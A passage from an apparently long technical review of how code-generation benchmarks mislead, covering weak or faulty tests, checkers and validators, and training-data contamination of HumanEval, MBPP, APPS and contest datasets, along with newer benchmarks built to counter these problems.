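The 886 is the 890 problems minus the four that GPT-Neo actually solved. Dividing by 886 gives the share of unsolved problems that were counted as solved, while dividing by 12 gives the share of problems counted as solved that were actually unsolved. Both calculations are correct, but interpreting a score requires the second.

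The rates differ so much because GPT-Neo failed almost every problem. The tests accepted only eight of its 886 wrong programs, fewer than one in a hundred, but that was twice the number of correct programs. GPT-Neo therefore appeared to solve 12 of the 890 two-test problems, or 1.3 per cent, when it had solved four, or 0.4 per cent.

The 60 per cent that Li and colleagues found for APPS is also a share of accepted programs, so it doesn't contradict the figure of less than 1 per cent. It is close to the table's 67 per cent partly by chance, since Li and colleagues drew many more samples and included problems with more tests. If the 18 programs in the table come from the same run as GPT-Neo's published scores, at least nine of the 56 problems it apparently solved are false positives.

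### EvalPlus: adding tests to HumanEval and MBPP

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a HumanEval task in which a function must return the common elements of two lists in ascending order, without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements but then put them into a set, a Python collection that doesn't keep its contents in order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order anyway, as they did in HumanEval's tests. But if both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6 in the standard version of Python.

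Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a program that generates many more tests for an existing benchmark. It first prompts ChatGPT with a task's reference solution and a few test inputs to generate about 30 seed inputs per task that might expose errors. ChatGPT can generate inputs that meet complicated requirements, such as strings that must be palindromes, but it is too slow and expensive to generate thousands of them.

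EvalPlus therefore makes small changes to the seeds, depending on their type. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or replaces part of a string. It adds each valid new input to the pool and may change it again. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, subtracting 1 twice turns 11 into 10 and then 9, which exposes a function that treats every odd number above 1 as prime.

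Some of the new inputs break the task's rules, for example by giving a negative number to a function meant only for positive ones. A correct program could do anything with such an input, so it should not fail because of the result. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a line of code such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it.

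EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to write the expected outputs by hand, but the reference solution must be correct. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote them. A missing pair of brackets made one date-checking function reject every date with a day above 30, so a new test for 31 December based on that function would have failed every correct program.

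The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task. Liu and colleagues count 9.6 for the original, including four tasks that run more than 100 random checks each. With one program per task under greedy decoding, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | Fall (points) | Share of accepted programs that failed the new tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
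| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 12.2 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 9.8 | 13 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 73.2 | 64.6 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 | 6 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 51.8 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 18 |
| StarCoder, 15 billion | 34.1 | 29.3 | 4.8 | 14 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 32.9 | 26.8 | 6.1 | 19 |

The paper's headline reductions of up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent are relative to the original scores, so they are larger than the falls in percentage points. The shares in the last column are well below the 30 per cent that Li and colleagues found for HumanEval. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' programs came from a weaker model with 200 attempts per task.

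Liu and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking changed. ChatGPT was level with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ahead of Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, but behind both on HumanEval+. The evidence is thin, since ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama are only two tasks apart on HumanEval+. When the researchers estimated pass@1 from random samples instead, ChatGPT scored 62.5 per cent on HumanEval+ and WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 54.5 per cent.

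Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues made a smaller set by choosing tests that together still caught the wrong programs they had, including reference solutions with deliberately inserted bugs. To evaluate a model, they chose the tests without using its own wrong programs. With 16 tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent, close to its 76.2 on the full set. But when they chose about 11 tests per task just to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0 per cent, almost as high as on the original HumanEval. Running every part of a program can miss errors that appear only with particular values.

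The same project produced MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The project's leaderboard shows scores before and after the extra tests.

### Why correct programs fail

Some contest problems have several valid answers. A benchmark that compares each output with one stored answer, as CodeContests does, rejects correct programs that give a different valid answer. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, assumed that APPS had no false negatives, because its tests came from websites with many users.

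Suppose a program must order courses so that prerequisites come first, and algebra is a prerequisite for both geometry and statistics. Geometry and statistics can follow algebra in either order, so there are two valid answers. Storing all valid answers soon becomes impractical, since even ten courses without prerequisites have 3,628,800 possible orders.

A checker solves this problem. This separate program reads the input and the answer and decides whether the answer is valid. For the courses, it would confirm that each one appears exactly once and then check the prerequisites. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that 25.4 per cent of the contest problems in its dataset needed more than a text comparison. Some problems also need an interactor, a program that exchanges messages with the contestant's program while it runs (*AutoCode*, 2025).

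A checker can be hard to write because checking an answer sometimes means solving another difficult problem, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), who make this point in *CodeHacker*, had language models write most of their checkers, and human experts had to intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

Correct programs can also fail when a test breaks the problem's rules. If a problem limits its input to 100 numbers, a programmer may reserve space for exactly 100, and a test with 101 can crash the program. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, used language models to write a validator for each CodeContests problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules. Only 67.1 per cent of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. Li and colleagues had kept a mutated input only if 30 correct programs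 produced the same output, but correct programs can produce the same output even when the input is invalid.

### True positive and true negative rates

Researchers can measure the quality of tests by running them on programs already known to be right or wrong. They usually report two rates:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs rejected / all wrong programs

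Missing checkers and invalid tests lower the true positive rate, and tests that miss errors lower the true negative rate. The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on both rates and on how often the model writes correct programs. In the APPS check, problems with two tests had a true negative rate of 878/886, or 99.1 per cent, yet two-thirds of the accepted programs were wrong.

If q is the share of a model's programs that are really correct, the tests accept this share of all its programs:

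q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × (1 − true negative rate)

With both rates at 90 per cent, this gives:

| Programs that are really correct (%) | Programs the tests accept (%) | Accepted programs that are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 92 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 90 | 82 | 1.2 |

The same tests overstate the weak model's score and understate the strong model's. As models improve, they lose more points to false negatives and gain fewer from false positives. The calculation assumes that each rate is the same for every model, which is unlikely to be exactly true, because a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch.

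### New tests for contest problems

Wang and colleagues replaced the tests in CodeContests. For each problem, one language model writes a generator (a program that produces inputs of different sizes and kinds) and about 20 commands for running it. A short generator can produce a network with a million points, which a model couldn't write out itself. A second model writes the validator, which sends errors back so that the first model can correct its generator. The researchers also had checkers written for every problem and dropped 1,920 unsuitable problems, such as those that needed a picture.

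They then compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each. The original tests rejected at least 90 per cent of the correct submissions for over 4,000 problems. A model had almost no chance of passing these problems, even with correct programs. Li and colleagues read only accepted programs in their own check, so they could not have noticed this. But nearly all CodeContests problems are in the training set, so the result doesn't show how many of the 165 test problems are affected.

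Wang and colleagues counted a problem as reliable if both its true positive and true negative rates were high. Even with an average of only 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80 per cent more reliable problems than CodeContests, which averaged 101. With an average of 98 tests, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many reliable problems as CodeContests.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added feedback to test generation. GPT-5 writes a generator, and software runs the resulting tests on programs known to be correct or wrong. GPT-5 then receives a list of the wrong programs that passed and the correct ones that failed, and revises the generator and its commands. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if the tests accept at least 95 per cent of a problem's correct programs and reject at least 90 per cent of its wrong ones.

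They measured several sets of tests on about 11 million programs:

| Tests | Average tests per problem | True positive rate (%) | True negative rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.18 | 81.52 |
| CodeContests+, small version | 25 | 85.68 | 86.03 |
| CodeContests+, large version | 97 | 83.84 | 89.35 |
| HardTests | not given | 68.06 | 89.17 |
| CodeContests-O, before revision | not given | 86.04 | 89.42 |
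| CodeContests-O, published result | 40 | 89.35 | 90.30 |

The rates in Cai and colleagues' published paper match those that an earlier version gives for the tests after two rounds of revision. The tests improved most at accepting correct programs. But the programs used to evaluate the tests appear to include those used to improve them, so the tests may do less well on other programs. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which also generated new tests for the CodeContests problems, reports rates of 91.4 and 87.8 per cent, though not necessarily on the same programs.

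HardTests, the dataset from He and colleagues' paper, has 26,600 problems from 13 contest websites. To make the tests for each problem, a language model writes ten small inputs directly, then writes generators for larger ones. If the possible answers are YES and NO, it writes a separate generator for each, so that a program can't pass by always printing the same word. It also describes plausible but flawed programs and writes generators for inputs that should make them fail.

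He and colleagues show why random inputs aren't enough with a problem about a tree, a network that branches out from a single root. The program must add up the distances from every point to the root. A simple method walks from each point to the root. If each new point attaches to a randomly chosen earlier one, this method takes about 1.1 million steps on a tree with 100,000 points, because most points are close to the root. If the points form a single chain, it takes about 5 billion. A random generator would practically never produce that chain.

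To get the expected outputs, He and colleagues ran up to eight human solutions and looked for two that agreed on more than 90 per cent of the inputs. They judged the tests by submitting programs to the original websites and comparing the verdicts. Precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) was on average 11.22 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and up to 40 points higher for difficult problems. The true positive rate rose by 11.03 points.

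That improvement is hard to reconcile with the 68.06 per cent in the table above. Shi and colleagues also measured HardTests on 1,000 problems with a single correct output, after removing invalid inputs with their own validators, and got a true positive rate of 98.33 per cent. On another 1,000 problems, which needed special checkers, the rate was 86.56 per cent. So the results depend heavily on the validators, the checkers and the collection of programs, and rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

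### Effects on training

Because reinforcement learning turns test results into rewards, better tests should also produce better models. Cai and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different sets of tests and measured its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems:

| Tests used in training | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.05 |
| HardTests | 26.54 |
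| CodeContests | 27.10 |
| CodeContests+, large version | 29.61 |
| CodeContests-O | 34.57 |

The paper highlights an improvement of 9.52 points over the starting model. The gain over training on the original CodeContests is smaller, at 7.47 points. The starting model was weaker than the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 29.33 per cent without any of this training. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still scored slightly higher than the model trained on CodeContests-O, at 2.70 per cent against 2.45.

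Wang and colleagues found smaller gains with a 32-billion-parameter model. Training with CodeContests+ instead of CodeContests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 95.8 to 96.5 per cent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 on hard ones. HardTests also improved training, according to He and colleagues, but in Cai and colleagues' experiment it did slightly worse than the original CodeContests. That would make sense if HardTests really rejected a third of the correct programs there.

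### What more tests cannot fix

Adding tests can make grading worse as well as better. The large version of CodeContests+ rejects more wrong programs than the small one, but it also rejects more correct ones, as the table of Cai and colleagues' measurements shows. A program must pass every test, so each added test increases the chance that a defective one will reject a correct program. If each test independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of rejecting a correct program, 25 tests would reject about 2.5 per cent of correct programs and 764 tests would reject 53 per cent.

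Even good tests may miss a mistake that nobody anticipated. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading contests, reports true positive and true negative rates of 100 per cent, but only on the programs its makers had collected, and a new model can make a mistake that none of those programs contain.

Shi and colleagues tried to find such mistakes with CodeHacker, a system that reads a program, runs small experiments on it and writes inputs aimed at its weak points. Codeforces contestants do something similar when they "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it. The researchers tried CodeHacker on programs that had passed the tests in CodeContests+ but failed the official ones, and so were known to be wrong. With DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful model, it broke 64.83 per cent of them.

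Shi and colleagues regraded five sets of results from recent models with the new inputs, and pass@1 fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 83.3 to 81.6 per cent, and the weakest entry, Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, dropped from 51.0 to 47.5 per cent. These drops are much smaller than those on HumanEval+, partly because the tests in CodeContests+ were already stronger than HumanEval's.

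Adding tests can't fix an unclear task description either. In MBPP's task 11, the function must remove the first and last occurrence of a character, but the description doesn't cover a string that contains the character only once. Given the string `lab` and the letter `l`, a programmer could reasonably remove the `l`, since it is both the first and the last occurrence, or raise an error, since there aren't two to remove. A new test for this case would impose one interpretation and fail programs that followed the other.

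Liu and colleagues suggest including the input contracts in the prompt, which would at least specify the permitted inputs. They also mention formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program is correct for every permitted input. This would not depend on a limited set of tests, but someone would still have to state exactly what the program should do with `lab`.

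## Contamination: when models have already seen the answers

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's tasks or solutions, or close copies of them. Better tests can't correct for it, because a memorised solution can pass them too.

For example, the HumanEval task `is_happy` is to check whether a string is "happy", meaning it has at least three letters and any three consecutive letters are all different. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) gave a commercial model only the start of the prompt, which broke off before this definition. The model supplied the definition, including the minimum length. It could hardly have guessed the rule, so it had probably trained on the task. This is stronger evidence than ChatGPT's repetition of the wrong median in Task 47. The match was less close in another of the paper's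 four examples, where the model left out the requirement to count only letters in even positions, although the prompt named HumanEval as the source.

### How a benchmark gets into a model

Matton and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, describe three routes to contamination. The most obvious is direct leakage, in which the training data contains the tasks. The team searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the results were exact copies, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset into their own projects. Tasks can also leak when researchers test a commercial model, because they send the tasks to its developer, who may later include a sample of user requests in the training data.

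Benchmarks can also leak through synthetic data, meaning tasks and solutions that a model has written for training other models. If the first model has memorised a benchmark, it may produce near-copies of its tasks. One of the roughly 110,000 entries in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset, is HumanEval's `longest` task with a slightly reworded docstring and almost the same examples. When Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct to the training of a Cohere model, its HumanEval score rose by 9 per cent and its MBPP score by 2 per cent. Its score on LBPP, a new benchmark they had written themselves, didn't change. LBPP's tasks are harder, though, so training on simple functions might have helped less there even without leakage.

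Finally, developers can overfit to a benchmark by using it to choose between versions of a model. If ten versions each have an 80 per cent chance of solving any HumanEval task, their scores will still differ by luck, and the best score will average about 85 per cent. A developer who reports that score overstates the model's ability by about five points. Real versions of one model tend to solve the same tasks, so the effect is usually smaller. Searching the training data cannot reveal this kind of overfitting, because it can happen even when the data contains none of the tasks.

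### Which benchmarks are most exposed

DJANGO, CoNaLa, APPS and CodeContests draw on public websites or code. HumanEval and MBPP use specially written tasks, but their makers published both sets in full.

APPS and CodeContests are probably the most exposed to contamination from their source material, since training data may contain many published solutions to the same problem. CodeContests splits its problems by date, but this doesn't protect against contamination in models with newer training data. HumanEval is probably the most exposed to contamination from copies of the benchmark itself, because it is small and popular. MBPP is vulnerable to both kinds, since its crowdworkers could consult the internet while writing the tasks. The code in DJANGO and CoNaLa is just as public, but their descriptions were new, and hardly anyone now uses either benchmark to compare leading models.

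According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), contamination also affects benchmarks made from whole code repositories, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, because of it.

### Searching for matching text

The simplest way to detect contamination is to look for identical text. Austin and colleagues compared the lines of MBPP's reference solutions with the English documents in their models' training data. They ignored indentation and left out lines that occur more than twice in MBPP, such as a bare `return`. For 32 of the 974 tasks (3.3 per cent), the training data contained more than half of the solution's lines.

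Other researchers look for matching runs of consecutive words or symbols. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) sorts matches into those in the question, those in the answer and those that span both. It also describes a method that can skip a few tokens, so that a small edit doesn't hide a copy.

Text matching works less well for code than for prose. Renaming one variable can change every line of a program without affecting what it does, so a strict search misses copies. A looser search also reports tasks that only sound alike. Matton and colleagues point out that "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" differ by one word but are completely different tasks.

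### Comparing the structure of programs

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, combined two measures of similarity. One is based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The other comes from Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism. It converts programs into syntax trees and compares their structure, so renaming variables makes no difference.

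Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and the higher of the two counts. These pairs of MBPP solutions and programs from the training data show why both are useful, and how they can go wrong:

| MBPP reference solution | Program in the training data | Text similarity | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks whether all items in `data` are different | makes the same check on `graph` | 79 | 93 |
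| finds the fewest squares that add up to a number | the same function, but mostly turned into comments | 91 | 0 |
| counts the numbers that are 0 or more | counts the numbers that are 0 or less | not given | 100 |

Riddell and colleagues call a task "seen" if its reference solution scores 100 on either measure. The last pair therefore counts as a perfect match, even though the two functions do different things. The method can also miss copies. Comparing the structure of every program would have taken too long, so they first ranked programs by text similarity and passed only the top 500 for each task to Dolos. A copy whose names had all been changed might not reach the top 500. A different correct solution to the same task might also go unnoticed, because they searched only for the reference.

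They searched the code in two public collections of training data. The Pile is a mixture of text and code, and the Stack consists of open-source code. They found these shares of the reference solutions:

| Benchmark | Seen in the Pile | Seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 tasks) | 20 tasks (12.2%) | 31 tasks (18.9%) |
| MBPP (500 test tasks) | 18 tasks (3.6%) | 104 tasks (20.8%) |

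A text-matching filter had already been used to remove both benchmarks from the Stack, but it clearly missed some copies or close equivalents.

Models did much better on the tasks whose solutions were in their training data. The StarCoderBase model in this table trained on the Stack, and CodeGen-NL trained on the Pile:

| Model | Benchmark | All tasks (%) | Seen tasks (%) | Unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
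| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | MBPP | 41.6 | 71.2 | 33.8 |
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion | HumanEval | 30.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| CodeGen-NL, 16 billion | HumanEval | 14.6 | 60.0 | 8.3 |

Easy tasks could produce the same pattern. Solutions to simple tasks are more likely to be in the training data because many programmers write them, and models are more likely to solve these tasks anyway. To test this explanation, Riddell and colleagues ran CodeGen-NL on the 104 MBPP tasks that StarCoderBase had seen, only two of which had a match in the Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5 per cent of the 104, compared with 19.6 per cent of all the test tasks. The tasks were not easier for a model trained on other data, which is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase.

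The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks seen in the Pile are also among the 31 seen in the Stack. The large gaps on HumanEval may therefore come partly from easier tasks.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. On the full MBPP test set, StarCoderBase led Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, by 23.8 percentage points. Without the tasks each model had seen, the lead fell to 16.8 points. The ranking of the three models stayed the same, but three models are too few to show whether contamination usually affects rankings.

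### A survey of 83 benchmarks

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, which also comes from the Stack. This required about 1.7 trillion comparisons, so they first used a fast approximate method called MinHash. It looks for texts with a high Jaccard similarity, which they calculated from pairs of neighbouring tokens:

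Jaccard similarity = pairs found in both texts / pairs found in either text

They set the threshold at 0.7. Experienced programmers then read the roughly 6,700 matches and confirmed 1,950 of them as real duplicates. The survey included four of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Leaked tasks | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| MBPP | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
| CoNaLa | 1 of about 2,880 | 0.03% |
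| APPS | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% (10.8% in the paper) |

The paper's leakage rate for APPS, 10.8 per cent, doesn't match its count of 108 leaks. If the researchers checked all 10,000 problems, the rate is 1.1 per cent. The higher rate would be correct for a sample of 1,000, but the paper doesn't mention one.

For HumanEval, Zhou and colleagues found three leaked tasks where Riddell and colleagues had found 31 in largely the same training data, probably mainly because Zhou and colleagues compared each task with whole files. Suppose a HumanEval function with 50 different pairs of tokens is copied into a file with 500. The Jaccard similarity is at most 50/500, or 0.1, so MinHash doesn't flag the file even though it contains the entire solution. Riddell and colleagues instead moved a window the length of the solution through each file. Their count includes some false matches, but the survey's low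 figures don't show that these benchmarks are uncontaminated.

Zhou and colleagues also tested StarCoder models on leaked and other problems from the APPS test set. The 7-billion-parameter version had a pass@1 of 4.4 per cent on the leaked problems and 0.9 per cent on the rest. The leaked group seems to have been small, since the published scores would fit 45 problems, of which the model solved six, each in one of three attempts. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the leaked problems may have been easier. Many of the matching files came from repositories of solutions to LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions. Unlike Riddell and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues didn't check difficulty.

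Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, could reveal leaked tasks. They concluded that detecting leaks without access to the training data remains difficult.

### Why estimates for MBPP range from 0.4 to 65.4 per cent

Dai and colleagues reported that 65.4 per cent of MBPP's test tasks were contaminated, about 20 times the share Austin and colleagues had found. The studies measured different things:

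| Study | Where the researchers searched | What counted as a match | Share of MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues, 2021 | training data of Google's models | more than half the solution's lines | 3.3% |
| Riddell and colleagues, 2024 | code in the Pile | a solution with the same text or structure | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues, 2024 | Python code in the Stack | a solution with the same text or structure | 20.8% |
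| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | the web, through Bing | a similar task description | 65.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | StarCoder's training data | a near-copy confirmed by programmers | 0.4% |

Dai and colleagues searched only for the task descriptions, counted any similarity above 0.7 as a match, and didn't check whether the page also had a solution. MBPP's descriptions average about 16 words, and many are ordinary requests. "Write a function to find the perimeter of a square" shares nine of its ten words with a request for the area, so a loose comparison could treat two different tasks as the same.

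The training data that Austin and colleagues searched was older than MBPP, so it could contain similar exercises but not copies of the benchmark. MBPP had been public for years by the time Dai and colleagues searched the web, so some of the matching pages may have been copies of it. Dai and colleagues also found many of the tasks on tutorial sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which crowdworkers may have used as sources.

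A page on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data either. Dai and colleagues used a detector that Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) introduced in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*. The original version also checks whether a matching page is in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, but Dai and colleagues describe only the web search.

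The 65.4 per cent is therefore best read as the share of tasks with similar descriptions online, and the 3.3 per cent as the share whose solutions overlapped substantially with one set of training data. Neither figure measures the share of tasks a current model has memorised.

### Rephrased copies

Training data can also contain a benchmark task in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such copies semantic duplicates. They searched for these duplicates in data from the later stages of training the language model Olmo 3. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two texts with few words in common can still have similar embeddings.

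They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on semantic duplicates of some benchmark tasks and tested them on other tasks from the same benchmark. With realistic amounts of contamination, scores on these other tasks could rise as much as they did after training on exact copies, or more. Scores on related benchmarks did not improve in this way, and training on examples that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates didn't help either. Removing every leaked task from the test set may therefore not be enough, because training on leaked tasks can also raise scores on the rest.

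Embeddings have the opposite weakness to text matching. They often place different tasks on the same topic close together, so someone still has to decide which pairs are equivalent. *TRACER* (2026), a detector for code models, rewrites differently structured descriptions into a common form before comparing them.

### Does overlap matter?

Some overlap is unavoidable, because basic tasks recur in ordinary code. MBPP's reference solution for finding the closest whole number below `n` is `return (N - 1)`, a line that must occur in many programs unrelated to MBPP. Human programmers have also seen most basic exercises before, and nobody would call it cheating to write a familiar loop from memory. Matton and colleagues suggest that there may be few enough short, self-contained exercises for synthetic datasets to cover most of them. Someone who only needs such functions has little reason to care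 whether a model memorises or reasons.

A model can still fail a task after seeing its solution. StarCoderBase failed the task above even though its training data contained similar solutions at least ten times. A line as common as `return n - 1` appears in so many contexts that the model may never connect it with the task's description. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), where models build whole codebases, even code that overlapped heavily with the public reference code often didn't work.

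Li, Guerin and Lin found similarly mixed effects on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy was up to 14 percentage points higher on contaminated questions in C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and up to 7 points higher in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But it barely differed in MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. Those results may not apply to code, where a model has to write a program instead of choosing an answer.

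Given these objections, we can't assume that every overlap inflates a score, but they don't explain the MBPP results. StarCoderBase did more than twice as well on seen tasks as on unseen ones, and the seen tasks weren't easier for CodeGen-NL. A high MBPP score is still evidence that a model can write common functions, even if it has memorised many of them, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar problem.

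### Newly written tasks

Matton and colleagues created LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a set of 161 tasks in the style of HumanEval, using writers who all had experience of competitive programming. The writers could invent a problem or take inspiration from textbooks that weren't freely available online, but they couldn't copy exercises from the web or use a language model's suggestions. The researchers checked that each task was hard to find with a web search, and rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or unclear.

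They tested 28 models with one attempt per task. The results included:

| Model | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | LBPP (%) | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 74 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 80 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 78 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 64 | 34 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2, 72 billion parameters | 74 | 67 | 42 | 11 | 7 |
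| Command R+ | 65 | 61 | 22 | 18 | 20 |

Every model did worse on LBPP than on HumanEval, by as much as 43 points. Contamination can't explain the whole drop, because the writers had to produce tasks that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve. This requirement may also have disadvantaged Cohere's other models, such as Command R+.

The changes in rank are more informative, since harder tasks alone would not necessarily reorder the models. Mistral Large was 2 points ahead of GPT-4o on HumanEval and 13 behind on LBPP. Contamination or overfitting could explain this, but Mistral Large might also be better at simple functions than at difficult ones. Smaller changes mean little because LBPP has only 161 tasks. Overall, scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated.

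The researchers published LBPP in full and accept that it may leak into training data just as HumanEval did. Dai and colleagues tried to delay this with MHPP (Mostly Hard Python Problems), 210 new tasks whose tests and reference solutions they keep private. Users submit their models' answers and receive only a report of the results. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 51.1 per cent on MHPP and 91.0 per cent on HumanEval, though MHPP is also deliberately harder.

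Matton and colleagues object that when a benchmark's tests are private, outsiders can't examine why answers fail and have to trust that the grading is correct. Keeping the tests private also protects only part of the benchmark, because anyone who evaluates a commercial model still has to send its developer the task descriptions.

### Altered tasks

An easier option is to change existing tasks. ReCode, for instance, alters the function names and docstrings in HumanEval. If a model has memorised only the exact wording, its score should fall. But a model that has learned the underlying solution can still use it, and results from Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that rewording a task doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on it.

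Changing the requirement is a stricter test. HumanEval's `solution` task is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. A new version could ask for the sum of the even numbers in odd positions. A model that repeated the memorised program would fail, although the new task is no harder. However, the new version would need its own tests and reference solution, and a model might still benefit from having memorised most of the program.

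### Collecting new problems continuously

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) keeps adding problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It uses the date of each contest to test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. If the developer hasn't published that cutoff date, it uses the model's release date. By May 2024, LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from the previous 13 months, with an average of 17 tests each.

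The dates also let researchers look for contamination without access to the training data. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60 per cent of LeetCode problems from May 2023, but almost none from September. A version of the model trained to follow instructions also did much worse on problems published after August, just before its release. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems from November 2023, its official cutoff date, onwards.

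The monthly scores are noisy because the 235 LeetCode problems cover about 13 months, or only around 18 problems a month. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drop comparable to the DeepSeek models', which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder. The DeepSeek models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable. The most likely explanation is that the DeepSeek models' training data included LeetCode problems, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding of many LeetCode repositories in StarCoder's data.

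Jain and colleagues also compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8 per cent on HumanEval+ but only 26.3 per cent on the easy problems. Fine-tuned open models often had gaps like this, while models without fine-tuning and commercial models did about equally well on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models overfit to HumanEval. Synthetic training data that resembles HumanEval could cause this even if it contained no exact copies.

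With continuous collection, the newest models can be tested only on the newest problems, so their scores rest on a smaller sample. A fair comparison of two models with different cutoff dates has to use problems that are new to both. A new contest problem may also resemble an old one.

Researchers were still using LiveCodeBench in 2026, when *TRACER* included its sixth version alongside HumanEval and MBPP. Every version contains old problems as well as new ones, so naming the version doesn't rule out contamination. A score is hard to interpret without the dates of the problems and the model's training cutoff.

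## Python, other languages and domain-specific languages

Five of the six benchmarks require Python. CodeContests also includes human solutions in C++ and Java, and a program in any language can pass its tests because they compare only text input and output. The miner behind CoNaLa also worked on Java, but the benchmark contains only Python, and MCoNaLa extended it to more human languages without adding programming languages. None of the six tests a domain-specific language, which is a language built for one kind of task, such as SQL for database queries or Verilog for circuits.

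### From small languages to Python

Before large language models, most systems that generated programs wrote them in small languages designed for the purpose. One well-known application was generating text-editing programs for spreadsheets. Python allows far too many programs for a computer to try them all, but a small language makes such a search possible. For example, a language with ten operations has only 100,000 possible five-step programs.

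Austin and colleagues presented MBPP as a step beyond this work. They wrote that the older methods had limited uses because they mostly could not handle languages such as Python and C++. Some earlier systems, including those tested on DJANGO, were exceptions. A language model learns a language's grammar from examples, so developers don't have to build it into the system.

The same paper introduced a second dataset, MathQA-Python, by translating a domain-specific language into Python. The original MathQA dataset pairs mathematical word problems with short programs that solve them. In one problem, two people 15 km apart start walking towards each other at 4 pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour, and the question is when they meet:

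| Step | MathQA's language | Python | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
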